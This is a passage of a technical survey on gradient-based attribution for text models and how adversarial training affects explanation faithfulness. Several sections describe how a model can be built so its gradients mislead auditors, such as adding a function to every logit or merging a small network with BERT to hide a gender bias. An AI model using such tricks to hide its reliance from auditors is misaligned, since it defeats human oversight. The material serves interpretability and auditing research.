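A gradient can pass the randomisation tests and still be a poor guide to a model's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a short piece of algebra. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, its probability is

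$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The new probability is

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i(x)$$

so every prediction stays exactly the same. But the gradient of the logit changes from $\nabla f_i(x)$ to $\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the gradient can be made to highlight anything.

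The invented film-review classifier that relied on the website name "CineBlog" has a positive logit of −1 plus the word weights and a negative logit that is always 0. Here $g$ adds 5 for "wonderful" and 5 for "moving", and subtracts 3 for "CineBlog".

| Gradient with respect to the presence of | "CineBlog" | "wonderful" | "moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit, original classifier | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
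| Positive logit after adding $g$ | 0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Positive minus negative logit, before and after | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

After the change, the gradient of the positive logit looks sensible but leaves out the only word that matters. The classifier still labels every review as it did before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same trick on VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

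The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to explain the difference between two logits. The function $g$ cancels, as it also does in the test of circuits that subtracts the logit for the wrong name from the logit for the right one. The gradient of the loss is safe for the same reason:

$$\nabla \ell_i=-\nabla f_i+\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every term contributes $-\nabla g+\nabla g\sum_j p_j$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

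However, the loss gradient is also a poor guide if the loss has tiny, steep ripples. Srinivas and Fleuret add $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, with very small $\epsilon$ and very large $m$. If $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=1{,}000{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 1,000. Integrated gradients would barely change, because the ripple's slopes cancel along the path. For a one-dimensional input, the ripple changes the attribution by at most $2\epsilon$.

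There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a shift or ripple that misleads the way a designed one does. But the algebra shows that it could, so readable gradients don't prove that the gradients reveal how a network tells classes apart. To find out what makes real gradients readable, Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea that each logit also measures how typical an image is of its class. If so, changing an image along the gradient of the dog logit would make it look more like a typical dog, whether or not the gradient revealed how the network tells dogs from cats.

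They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and pushed the logits towards or away from such a measure. They then generated images by following each network's gradient from random starting points and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
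| Logits pushed towards a measure of typicality | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Logits pushed away from it | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The two networks in the bottom rows were almost equally accurate, but their gradients led to very different images. The displayed gradients followed a similar pattern and were clearest with the gradient penalty and with training that pushed the logits towards typicality. The networks didn't make identical predictions, so their decision rules may have differed too. Still, the experiment supports the view that a readable gradient can reflect what a network has learned about the data more than how it chooses between classes.

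Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that training for smoothness or robustness makes gradients less arbitrary. This is plausible for ripples in the loss if training directly penalises large gradients. Adversarial training is a weaker safeguard, because a ripple of height 0.001 raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.001. It doesn't protect against the shift, which adds the same function $g$ to every logit. The min-max objective depends only on the loss, which the shift leaves unchanged, so the shifted model is exactly as robust but can have arbitrary logit gradients.

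Srinivas extends the argument to internal features. One could apply a complicated reversible transformation to a layer's activations and undo it before the next layer. The model's behaviour would stay the same, but its features might no longer be recognisable. He thinks training should make features less arbitrary too, but regards which method to use as an open question.

### A text classifier with misleading gradients

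Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built text classifiers whose gradients hid what the classifiers relied on. They trained a small network to give every class nearly the same probability but have a very large gradient on the first word of the text. They merged this network with an ordinary BERT classifier by adding the two outputs. BERT determined nearly all the predictions, while the small network dominated the gradient.

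The merged sentiment classifier was 92.8% accurate and the original was 92.7% accurate, and the two agreed on 99% of sentences. The researchers also tested natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of examples in which the first word got the highest score.

| Attribution | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, merged | Inference, original | Inference, merged |
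|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3 | 99.5 | 0.6 | 98.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 97.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

These attributions used the gradient of the loss, so adding the same amount to every logit would not have changed them. The small network's outputs must have contained small differences between classes that changed steeply with the input, like the sine ripple. That also explains why integrated gradients resisted the manipulation. But when Wang and colleagues first trained BERT to have smaller gradients, the first word got the highest integrated-gradients score in 47.8% of sentiment examples, though in only 5.6% of natural language inference examples.

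They also hid a gender bias in a classifier. They had trained it to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. With plain gradients, the average score of gender pronouns fell from 0.017 to 0.006 after merging, below the average for all tokens. Integrated gradients still revealed the bias.

This was deliberate sabotage by people with full control of the model, and there is little reason to expect adversarial training to have the same effect by accident. The result still matters to auditors, who may have to examine a model whose developer wants it to look unbiased.

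### Inputs reduced to nonsense

Explanations can also mislead without sabotage. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that gradient times input ranked as least important, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. This reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", although one would expect the most important words to remain. The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

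The experiments used models that answered questions about a text, answered questions about a picture, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The shortened inputs had only about two words on average. People shown the shortened questions about a text scored 31.7 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, compared with 80.6 for the full questions. When people chose between these shortened questions and ones with words removed at random, they picked each about equally often.

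An attribution that looks wrong can be an accurate description of a model that behaves strangely. In one example, a model was asked where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying text mentioned two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score. Without that word, it was impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the model's answer and confidence hardly changed, so the low score was accurate. In other examples, the scores themselves were unstable. Removing a single unimportant word turned "advertisement" from the most important word in a question into the least important.

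Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about fragments of text. They continued training the models on the shortened inputs, this time rewarding uncertainty. Afterwards, the shortened questions about a text averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. But this training targeted the same kind of input that the test produces, so the longer questions don't show that explanations of the model's answers to full questions had improved.

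These models predate today's large language models, so the exact results may not carry over. But Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning about large language models and cut-up text suggests that the difficulty with fragments persists.

### Deletion scores

Most numerical tests of faithfulness on text are forms of erasure. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives its original prediction, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out. Two common scores are

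$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here $x\setminus r$ is the text without the chosen words, and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Some researchers, including Resck and colleagues, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

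The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) tests a whole ranking. The experimenter removes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to $K$, and averages the drops:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[p(x)-p(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words. Some versions leave out the term for $k=0$, which is always zero, so published values aren't always comparable.

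For the CineBlog review, the total of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.91 that the review is positive. The scores for two explanations are:

| Words ranked highest | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AOPC ($K=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", "moving" | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| "CineBlog" | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

For AOPC, the remaining words follow in order of weight. All three scores correctly favour "CineBlog". They use probabilities, as Srinivas and Fleuret recommend. The shift would have invalidated the test if they had used logits, because deleting "CineBlog" from the input leaves the altered classifier's positive logit unchanged.

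The main objection is that deletion creates texts unlike any the model saw in training. If the output changes, the model may have lost important information, or it may be reacting unpredictably to broken sentences. The "did" example shows the opposite error, where the output stays the same even though almost all the information is gone.

Comparing two models makes this worse, because their scores can differ even when their explanations are equally faithful. Doubling every weight in the CineBlog classifier, including the constant, leaves every label and every ranking of words the same, but it makes the classifier more confident and raises the comprehensiveness of "CineBlog" from 0.58 to 0.79.

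Robustness can have a similar effect. A model that keeps its prediction when words are missing or altered will tend to get a good sufficiency score with almost any explanation, because a few arbitrary words may be enough to preserve the prediction. The same stability would tend to lower its comprehensiveness score. A deletion test could therefore make an adversarially trained classifier look better or worse than a standard one even if their attributions were equally faithful.

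Srinivas and Fleuret faced this problem with images. They removed the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. Networks with more readable gradients kept more accuracy, but they may simply have been less sensitive to missing pixels. To rule this out, they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the images given to a single standard ResNet. The more readable gradients still preserved more accuracy, even compared with the ResNet's own gradients.

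That rules out differences in how well the networks tolerate deletion. But a gradient from another network can't directly show what the standard network computed. The gradient may have scored well because it marked the object, which most accurate classifiers rely on. A more direct check is to subtract the score of a random ranking on the same model, as Kim and colleagues did with images. If the robust model also does well with random rankings, its good score isn't evidence of better attributions. Even with this check, sentences with deleted words are still unfamiliar to the models, and differences in confidence can still affect the gap between the real and random scores.

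Recent studies of large language models mostly compare attribution methods within the same model, which avoids some of these problems. Liu and colleagues tested methods by deleting tokens from the inputs of six models on two tasks, translation and predicting the last word of a passage. Two of their new gradient methods beat established ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One measures a token's effect on all the predicted probabilities, and the other measures its effect on the model's uncertainty.

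*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses six models and applies four tests of faithfulness, including deletion. One of the methods it compares, ReAgent, replaces each token with plausible alternatives instead of leaving a gap, so the altered text stays closer to normal language. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes scores that control how much of the input's information remains, because an explanation that keeps more of the text has an unfair advantage.

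### Planting a known answer

With deletion tests, researchers have to infer which words mattered. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead trained models on data in which they already knew some of the words that should matter. They took two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and made each 20% larger by adding altered copies of some examples. The altered copies contained special tokens that determined the label.

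In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a harder version, a token indicated its label only if a third token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens decided the label. The researchers chose the new labels at random, so the original words in the altered copies did not help predict them.

Tests on new texts containing the special tokens showed that the models had learned the rule. BERT and a recurrent network were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time. The successful models must therefore have used the special tokens, so a faithful attribution should rank those tokens at the top.

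Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the planted rule, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the rule. Mean rank is the average position of the rule's lowest-ranked token. If an attribution ranks a rule's two tokens 1st and 9th, precision is 50% and the rank is 9.

The results depended heavily on details that many users would overlook, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or whether the gradient came from logits or probabilities. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules. A method that others had dismissed as too simplistic did very well on BERT. The methods also disagreed on ordinary text. In one film review, the gradient's norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, and gradient times input gave it the lowest.

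This is the most convincing of the tests for text because it doesn't rely on human judgement or broken sentences. However, planted tokens are unusually easy to identify, so a method that finds one may still fail when a model combines weak evidence from a whole paragraph. Bastings and colleagues compared only attribution methods, but the procedure would also work well for comparing standard and robust models. One could train both on the same planted rule, confirm that both had learned it, and check whether the robust model's attributions ranked the planted tokens higher.

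### Small edits that change an SAE's concepts

A label such as "legal language" on an SAE feature helps an auditor only if the feature responds reliably to that concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They changed or added one token in a short text, using gradients to find promising candidates, and compared the SAE's most active features before and after.

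In Gemma 2 9B, an edit chosen to disrupt the most active features left only about 20–30% of them among the most active. Other edits nearly doubled the features' overlap with those of an unrelated text. Edits meant to switch off a particular active feature succeeded about 90% of the time.

Even a harmless edit, replacing one word with a synonym, reduced the overlap to 66–73%, depending on the model and SAE. But synonyms never switched any of the selected features on or off, so much of the change may have come from weaker features moving in or out of the top group.

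Li and colleagues conclude that the SAEs are fragile while the language models' own representations stay largely intact. To check this, they trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the edits, the classifiers' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by much less.

That shows that one broad property persisted, but the activations must still have changed enough to produce different features, because an SAE computes its features from the activations alone. Some of those changes may have been correct, since an added token can introduce a new topic, and replacing one token in a text of 10 to 20 tokens can change the meaning. The synonym test is better evidence of fragility, though its effects were much smaller.

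All of these language models had ordinary training. If adversarial training made a model's activations change less after small edits, the concepts an SAE identified would probably be more stable, and their labels more useful for monitoring. The features could still be as numerous and entangled as before.

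## Experiments with adversarially trained text classifiers

A handful of studies, mostly from 2021 to 2023, have compared explanations of standard and adversarially trained text classifiers. They tested recurrent networks, BERT, and BERT's successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all far smaller than current language models. The robust models often did better in deletion tests, but their explanations weren't reliably more stable. Almost nobody has checked those explanations against words that people marked as important.

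### Training on synonym swaps

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on texts with some words swapped for synonyms. Their method, A2T, ranks the words in a training text by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, then replaces them in that order with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. Each replacement must be the same part of speech, and the whole text must keep much the same meaning, as measured by a small language model. The classifier trains on both the altered texts and the originals. A variant, A2T-MLM, takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for a hidden word.

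To explain predictions, Yoo and Qi used LIME, which doesn't need gradients. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing (1,000 copies in this study), records the classifier's output on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weight of each word is its attribution. The researchers then calculated the AOPC, the average drop in confidence as they deleted up to ten of the top-ranked words, on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. In percentage points, the scores were:

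| Training | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
| Extra reworded texts | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Extra texts translated to German and back | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

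Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T can make models more interpretable. BERT's score rose on all three datasets, but only the gain on IMDB was large. They trained each model with three random seeds but don't report the spread of these scores, so the other two gains, of 0.8 and 0.4 points, could be due to chance.

The rise on IMDB may have occurred because LIME's ranking became more accurate, because the model came to depend on fewer words, or because it was more confident to begin with. Deleting random words from both models' inputs would have helped distinguish these explanations. LIME and AOPC also both work by deleting words, so a high score mostly shows that the model responds to deletions in a roughly additive way. An additive response would be a kind of simplicity, but it reveals little about the model's gradients.

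A measurement fault seems a more likely cause of RoBERTa's near-zero scores than the one Yoo and Qi suggest, which is that RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT. Rotten Tomatoes reviews are only about 20 words long, and RoBERTa classified about 88% of them correctly, so deleting up to ten words should have lowered its confidence even if the words had been ranked at random. The score of 0.39 for BERT trained on back-translated reviews looks like a similar problem, because that model was as accurate as standard BERT.

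The results for A2T-MLM are more informative. This training did make BERT harder to fool: the matching attack succeeded on 24.7% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, down from 37.7%. But the deletion score and accuracy both fell on Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Yoo and Qi point out that a word can fit the gap and still change the text's meaning, so the classifier may have learned to ignore words that matter. This agrees with theories from image models that gradients become readable only when training covers changes that people also ignore.

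Yoo and Qi also compared the vectors that BERT passes to its final classification layer for original and altered texts. After A2T training, these vectors were closer together under all six attacks they tried. Training therefore changed the model's internals, but they did not adjust the distances for vector length, so the distances would also fall if training had made every vector shorter.

### The same prediction for different reasons

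A robust classifier can label an altered text correctly while relying on different words than it did in the original. In an example from Chen and Ji (2022), *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, a short review calls a film of the opera Tosca "a treat", and an attack changes "treat" to "cure". An adversarially trained recurrent network labelled both versions positive, but integrated gradients ranked "treat" as the most important word in the first and "is" in the second. Some change in the ranking was probably justified, since "a cure" is hardly a synonym for "a treat" here.

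Chen and Ji's remedy, FLAT, learns an importance score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. During training, each word of a text stays in with probability $\phi$ and otherwise disappears behind a mask. For an original text $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{pred}}(x)+L_{\text{pred}}(x')+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\ne x_i'}\big|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_i')\big|$$

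$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual loss on the masked text, minus a bonus for keeping the masks as random as possible. The bonus keeps most words' scores near 0.5, so only words that clearly help or hurt the prediction move towards 1 or 0. The last term pushes the scores of swapped words together. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and "marvelous" has 0.3, swapping them adds $0.6\gamma$ to the loss. After training, the model multiplies each word's embedding by its score.

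Chen and Ji measured consistency by ranking the words of original and altered texts with integrated gradients and comparing the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of words is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table shows the results for the TextFooler attack, which swaps important words for synonyms.

| Dataset | BERT, standard | BERT, adversarial | BERT, FLAT | DeBERTa, standard | DeBERTa, adversarial | DeBERTa, FLAT |
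|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The share of word pairs that kept their order fell most on AG News, from about 70% to 62%. On the same dataset, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 12% to 31%.

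Chen and Ji tested two attacks on four datasets and four kinds of model, which gives 32 comparisons. Ordinary adversarial training raised consistency in 14, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 6. In recurrent and convolutional networks, consistency rose in 10 of 16 comparisons and fell in 3, while in the two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, it rose in 4 of 16 and fell in 9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign of a general improvement in transformers.

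The comparison may be slightly unfair to the robust models, because attacks usually have to alter more of a text to fool them, and larger alterations should change the explanations more. In a separate experiment on film reviews, *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found that TextFooler changed 10% of the words on average when attacking a standard BERT and 24% when attacking the paper's robust model. Some of Chen and Ji's adversarially trained models were also barely robust. On SST-2, their adversarially trained BERT classified 5.6% of attacked sentences correctly, compared with 4.7% for BERT with standard training.

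FLAT raised consistency in all 32 comparisons, but the method's design accounts for part of this. It trains synonyms to have similar importance scores, then multiplies the embeddings by those scores, which directly affects integrated gradients. Consistent explanations also aren't necessarily faithful. Always ranking words alphabetically, for example, would be fairly consistent but reveal nothing about the model. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) argues for nearly the opposite test, that a faithful explanation should change when an attack changes the model's reasoning.

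Attackers can also target the explanation itself. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) searched for word swaps that keep a medical classifier's prediction but change its attributions as much as possible. In their example, a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft, changing "happier" to "anything" left a standard model's rating and confidence unchanged. But the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions was −0.32, so many words switched from counting for the rating to counting against it. For an adversarially trained model, the most damaging swap gave −0.05, so the two explanations were still essentially unrelated. A model trained to keep its attributions stable reached 0.79.

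*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in the kind of networks used for images. Adversarial training typically made gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input changed, but it could also make them change more under perturbations that left the prediction unchanged.

### Training against changes in attention

Kitada and Iyatomi studied recurrent networks that compute a vector $h_t$ for each word $t$. The last layer classifies a weighted sum of these vectors, $\sum_t a_t h_t$. The attention weights $a_t$ add up to 1, and people often read them as explanations. Earlier work had found that these weights often disagree with gradients.

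Kitada and Iyatomi trained networks to resist worst-case changes to the raw scores behind attention weights. In one version, they built each change from the differences between the scores of words in the same text. They then measured how closely the attention weights correlated with each word's importance according to the gradient.

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial noise on embeddings | Random noise on attention | Adversarial noise on attention | Steered noise on attention |
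|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.891 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |

The steered version had the highest correlation on all ten datasets. The unsteered version had a higher correlation than standard training on nine, but it beat adversarial noise applied to word embeddings on only five. Random noise improved the predictions on all ten but lowered the correlation on eight, so better predictions can't explain why the correlation rose with adversarial noise.

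Part of the gain probably follows from how these networks are built. If $s_t$ is the raw attention score of word $t$ and $v$ is the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to the weighted sum, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_t}=a_t\,v+\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial h_t}$$

The vector $v$ is the same for every word, so the length of the first term is proportional to the attention weight. Training against changes in $s_t$ should shrink the second term, because the model learns not to react to those changes, and the gradient should then look more like the attention weights. This doesn't explain why random noise lowered the correlation. It also leaves out the recurrent network, which mixes information between words and which gradients at the word embeddings must pass through.

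If this account is right, the network has become simpler in one respect, because a word's influence comes less from shifting attention between words. But two scores can agree without either being faithful, and Kitada and Iyatomi did not test what the networks relied on. They also left transformers for future work. A transformer has many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights, so its gradients don't have this simple form.

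### Robust training with and without guided explanations

The best evidence that robust training can improve gradient attributions on text comes from an ablation in a larger study. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) combined two kinds of training for BERT. For robustness, they used virtual adversarial training on the embeddings and penalized large input gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez had tried that penalty on images. For explanation-guided training, they masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and trained the model's attention to match those scores, both with and without the masked tokens.

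They tested the attributions by keeping or removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the results. They rescaled sufficiency so that higher is better and an empty text scores zero. They also scored random rankings, which allows the same check that Kim and colleagues made on images. The table gives their results for integrated gradients on SST. The columns marked "above random" show the scores after subtracting the random score.

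| Training | Sufficiency | Random ranking | Above random | Comprehensiveness | Random ranking | Above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Both robustness methods only | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guidance only | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Guidance and gradient penalty | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
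| Guidance and virtual adversarial training | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Everything | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Robustness training alone did as well as the full method on this measure, and guidance alone barely helped. The other four attribution methods also improved with robustness training alone. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, rose from 0.04 to 0.32 above random on sufficiency and from 0.06 to 0.28 on comprehensiveness.

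Li, He and colleagues were puzzled that combining guidance with one robustness method gave lower sufficiency than guidance alone. Subtracting the random score also explains this result. Random rankings did worse too, so the models had mostly become worse at classifying fragments of text. Relative to random rankings, adding either robustness method improved sufficiency, and virtual adversarial training improved it far more than the gradient penalty did.

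Robustness training lowered the random scores on both measures, so the gain probably does not come from a general change in how the model reacts to missing words. A change in which words the model uses is harder to rule out. If a robust model relies on a few strong words and a standard model relies on many weak ones, even a perfect ranking will score higher on the robust model. An auditor would benefit whether the gain came from this difference or from a better ranking, but only a better ranking would make the attributions more faithful.

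The ablation covers one small dataset of film reviews. Macro F1, which is close to accuracy on this dataset, fell from 90.1 for the standard model to 85.2 with both robustness methods but no guidance, and it varied a lot between runs. Adding guidance raised it to 89.7.

The full method didn't help integrated gradients on every dataset. On Yelp, the lead of integrated gradients over random rankings grew from 0.02 to 0.18 in sufficiency and from 0.04 to 0.13 in comprehensiveness. On Amazon grocery reviews, sufficiency didn't improve relative to random rankings. It rose from 0.27 to 0.52, while the score for random rankings rose from 0.25 to 0.55. That model had become better at keeping its prediction with only a few words left, whichever words they were. DeepLift improved relative to random rankings on the same reviews, so the conclusion depends on the attribution method.

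Li, He and colleagues also tested whether four copies of a model, trained from different random starting weights but otherwise identical, gave similar explanations. For each pair of copies, they took the top quarter of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random selections would score about 0.14. Pairs of standard models scored between 0.33 and 0.44, and pairs trained with the full method scored between 0.41 and 0.56. This fits Srinivas's argument that training for smoothness makes gradients less arbitrary. However, the test used attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and it didn't separate the effect of robustness from that of guidance.

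It isn't clear how virtual adversarial training could have had such a large effect. The listed perturbation radius is only 0.00001, while a deletion test removes whole words. Any benefit must come from a wider change in the model, which the study didn't examine.

### Comparisons with words that people marked

Li, Hu and colleagues came closest to testing robust text models against human rationales, the words or sentences that people mark as the reasons for a label. Their classifier has a second output, trained on human examples, that marks the rationale. They trained the classifier on texts with names, places or numbers changed outside the rationale, and on texts with worst-case noise added to the embeddings. The table shows how well the model's marks matched the human ones, measured by token F1, where 100 is a perfect match.

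| Training | Movie Reviews | MultiRC (questions about a passage) |
|---|---|---|
| No altered inputs | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Altered texts only | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Embedding noise only | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Both | 50.6 | 57.3 |

The combined gain is larger than the variation between the three runs, which was about half a point. However, the altered texts kept the human marks, so they also served as extra labelled examples. On Movie Reviews, 1,198 altered texts were added to a training set of only 1,200 marked reviews. The second output was trained to reproduce the human marks, so a closer match means it got better at reproducing them. It doesn't show that the classifier used the marked words, or that its gradients would highlight them.

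Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, compared gradient attributions with human annotations in five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and OPT. They added noise such as typing errors, synonyms and masked words to the test texts. Synonyms and typing errors barely changed the attributions, while masking changed them a lot. All the models had ordinary training, so the study doesn't test how robust training affects explanations.

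One of their results suggests that training data may have an effect. When models were uncertain, their attributions tended to match human marks less well if they had been trained on clean film reviews, and better if they had been trained on messy social media posts. For RoBERTa with integrated gradients, the correlation between uncertainty and agreement with human marks was −0.27 on the film reviews and +0.38 on a hate speech dataset, with noisy texts included. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training on noisy text helps models find the important words when they are unsure, but leave an experiment with deliberately added training noise to future work. The datasets also differ in task, length and vocabulary, and only 62 of the film reviews had human marks.

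"Adversarial training" can also mean gradient reversal, in which a model learns to hide certain information from a second classifier. This method doesn't involve altered inputs. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses the term in this sense and scores integrated gradients for plausibility after the training.

Researchers still don't seem to have tested this directly. They could rank the words of each text by their gradients in a standard classifier and in an adversarially trained copy, then compare both rankings with human marks and with a random ranking. The 1,800 marked film reviews that Li, Hu and colleagues used would be enough for a first attempt.

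## Recovering text from the embeddings of robust encoders

The closest text counterpart to the image inversions of Engstrom and colleagues uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. One encoder turns images into vectors, the other does the same for captions, and training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP text encoders to resist small edits to the text, then tried to recover captions from their vectors by following gradients.

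### Training a text encoder to resist typing errors

The researchers started from an existing text encoder $f_0$, made a copy $f_\theta$, and trained the copy on

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{S_i'}\big\|f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|_2^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a caption and $S_i'$ is the same caption after one character edit. The inner maximum picks the edit that moves the embedding furthest from where the original encoder put it, and training moves the embedding back toward that point. Because the target is the original embedding, systems built around CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

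Under this objective, the copy starts with a loss of zero on unedited captions, so further training on them would have changed nothing. Any difference between the two encoders therefore comes from training on edited text.

The method, called LEAF, tests only a sample of edits because trying every possible one would take too long. It puts a space at 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and tries 50 random characters there. Changing even one character can change the meaning, as when "grizzly bear" becomes "grizzly beer", so LEAF accepts an edit only if it leaves the caption with fewer dictionary words than before. This rule allows "!rizzly" but not "beer".

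The training made the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 more robust to one-character attacks. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and attacked captions was 0.87 for the robust encoder and 0.56 for the standard one. The robust encoder was also more accurate at sorting attacked news stories by topic (60.1% compared with 44.7%), and almost as accurate on unaltered stories (73.9% compared with 74.4%).

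Typing errors that don't turn one word into another are closer than most text perturbations to changes that people ignore. Theories from image models predict that robustness to such changes makes gradients readable.

### Searching for the caption

Each encoder embedded 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. For each caption $S$, the search then looked for a text $S'$ whose embedding pointed in the same direction:

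$$\max_{S'}\;\cos\big(f_\theta(S'),\,f_\theta(S)\big)$$

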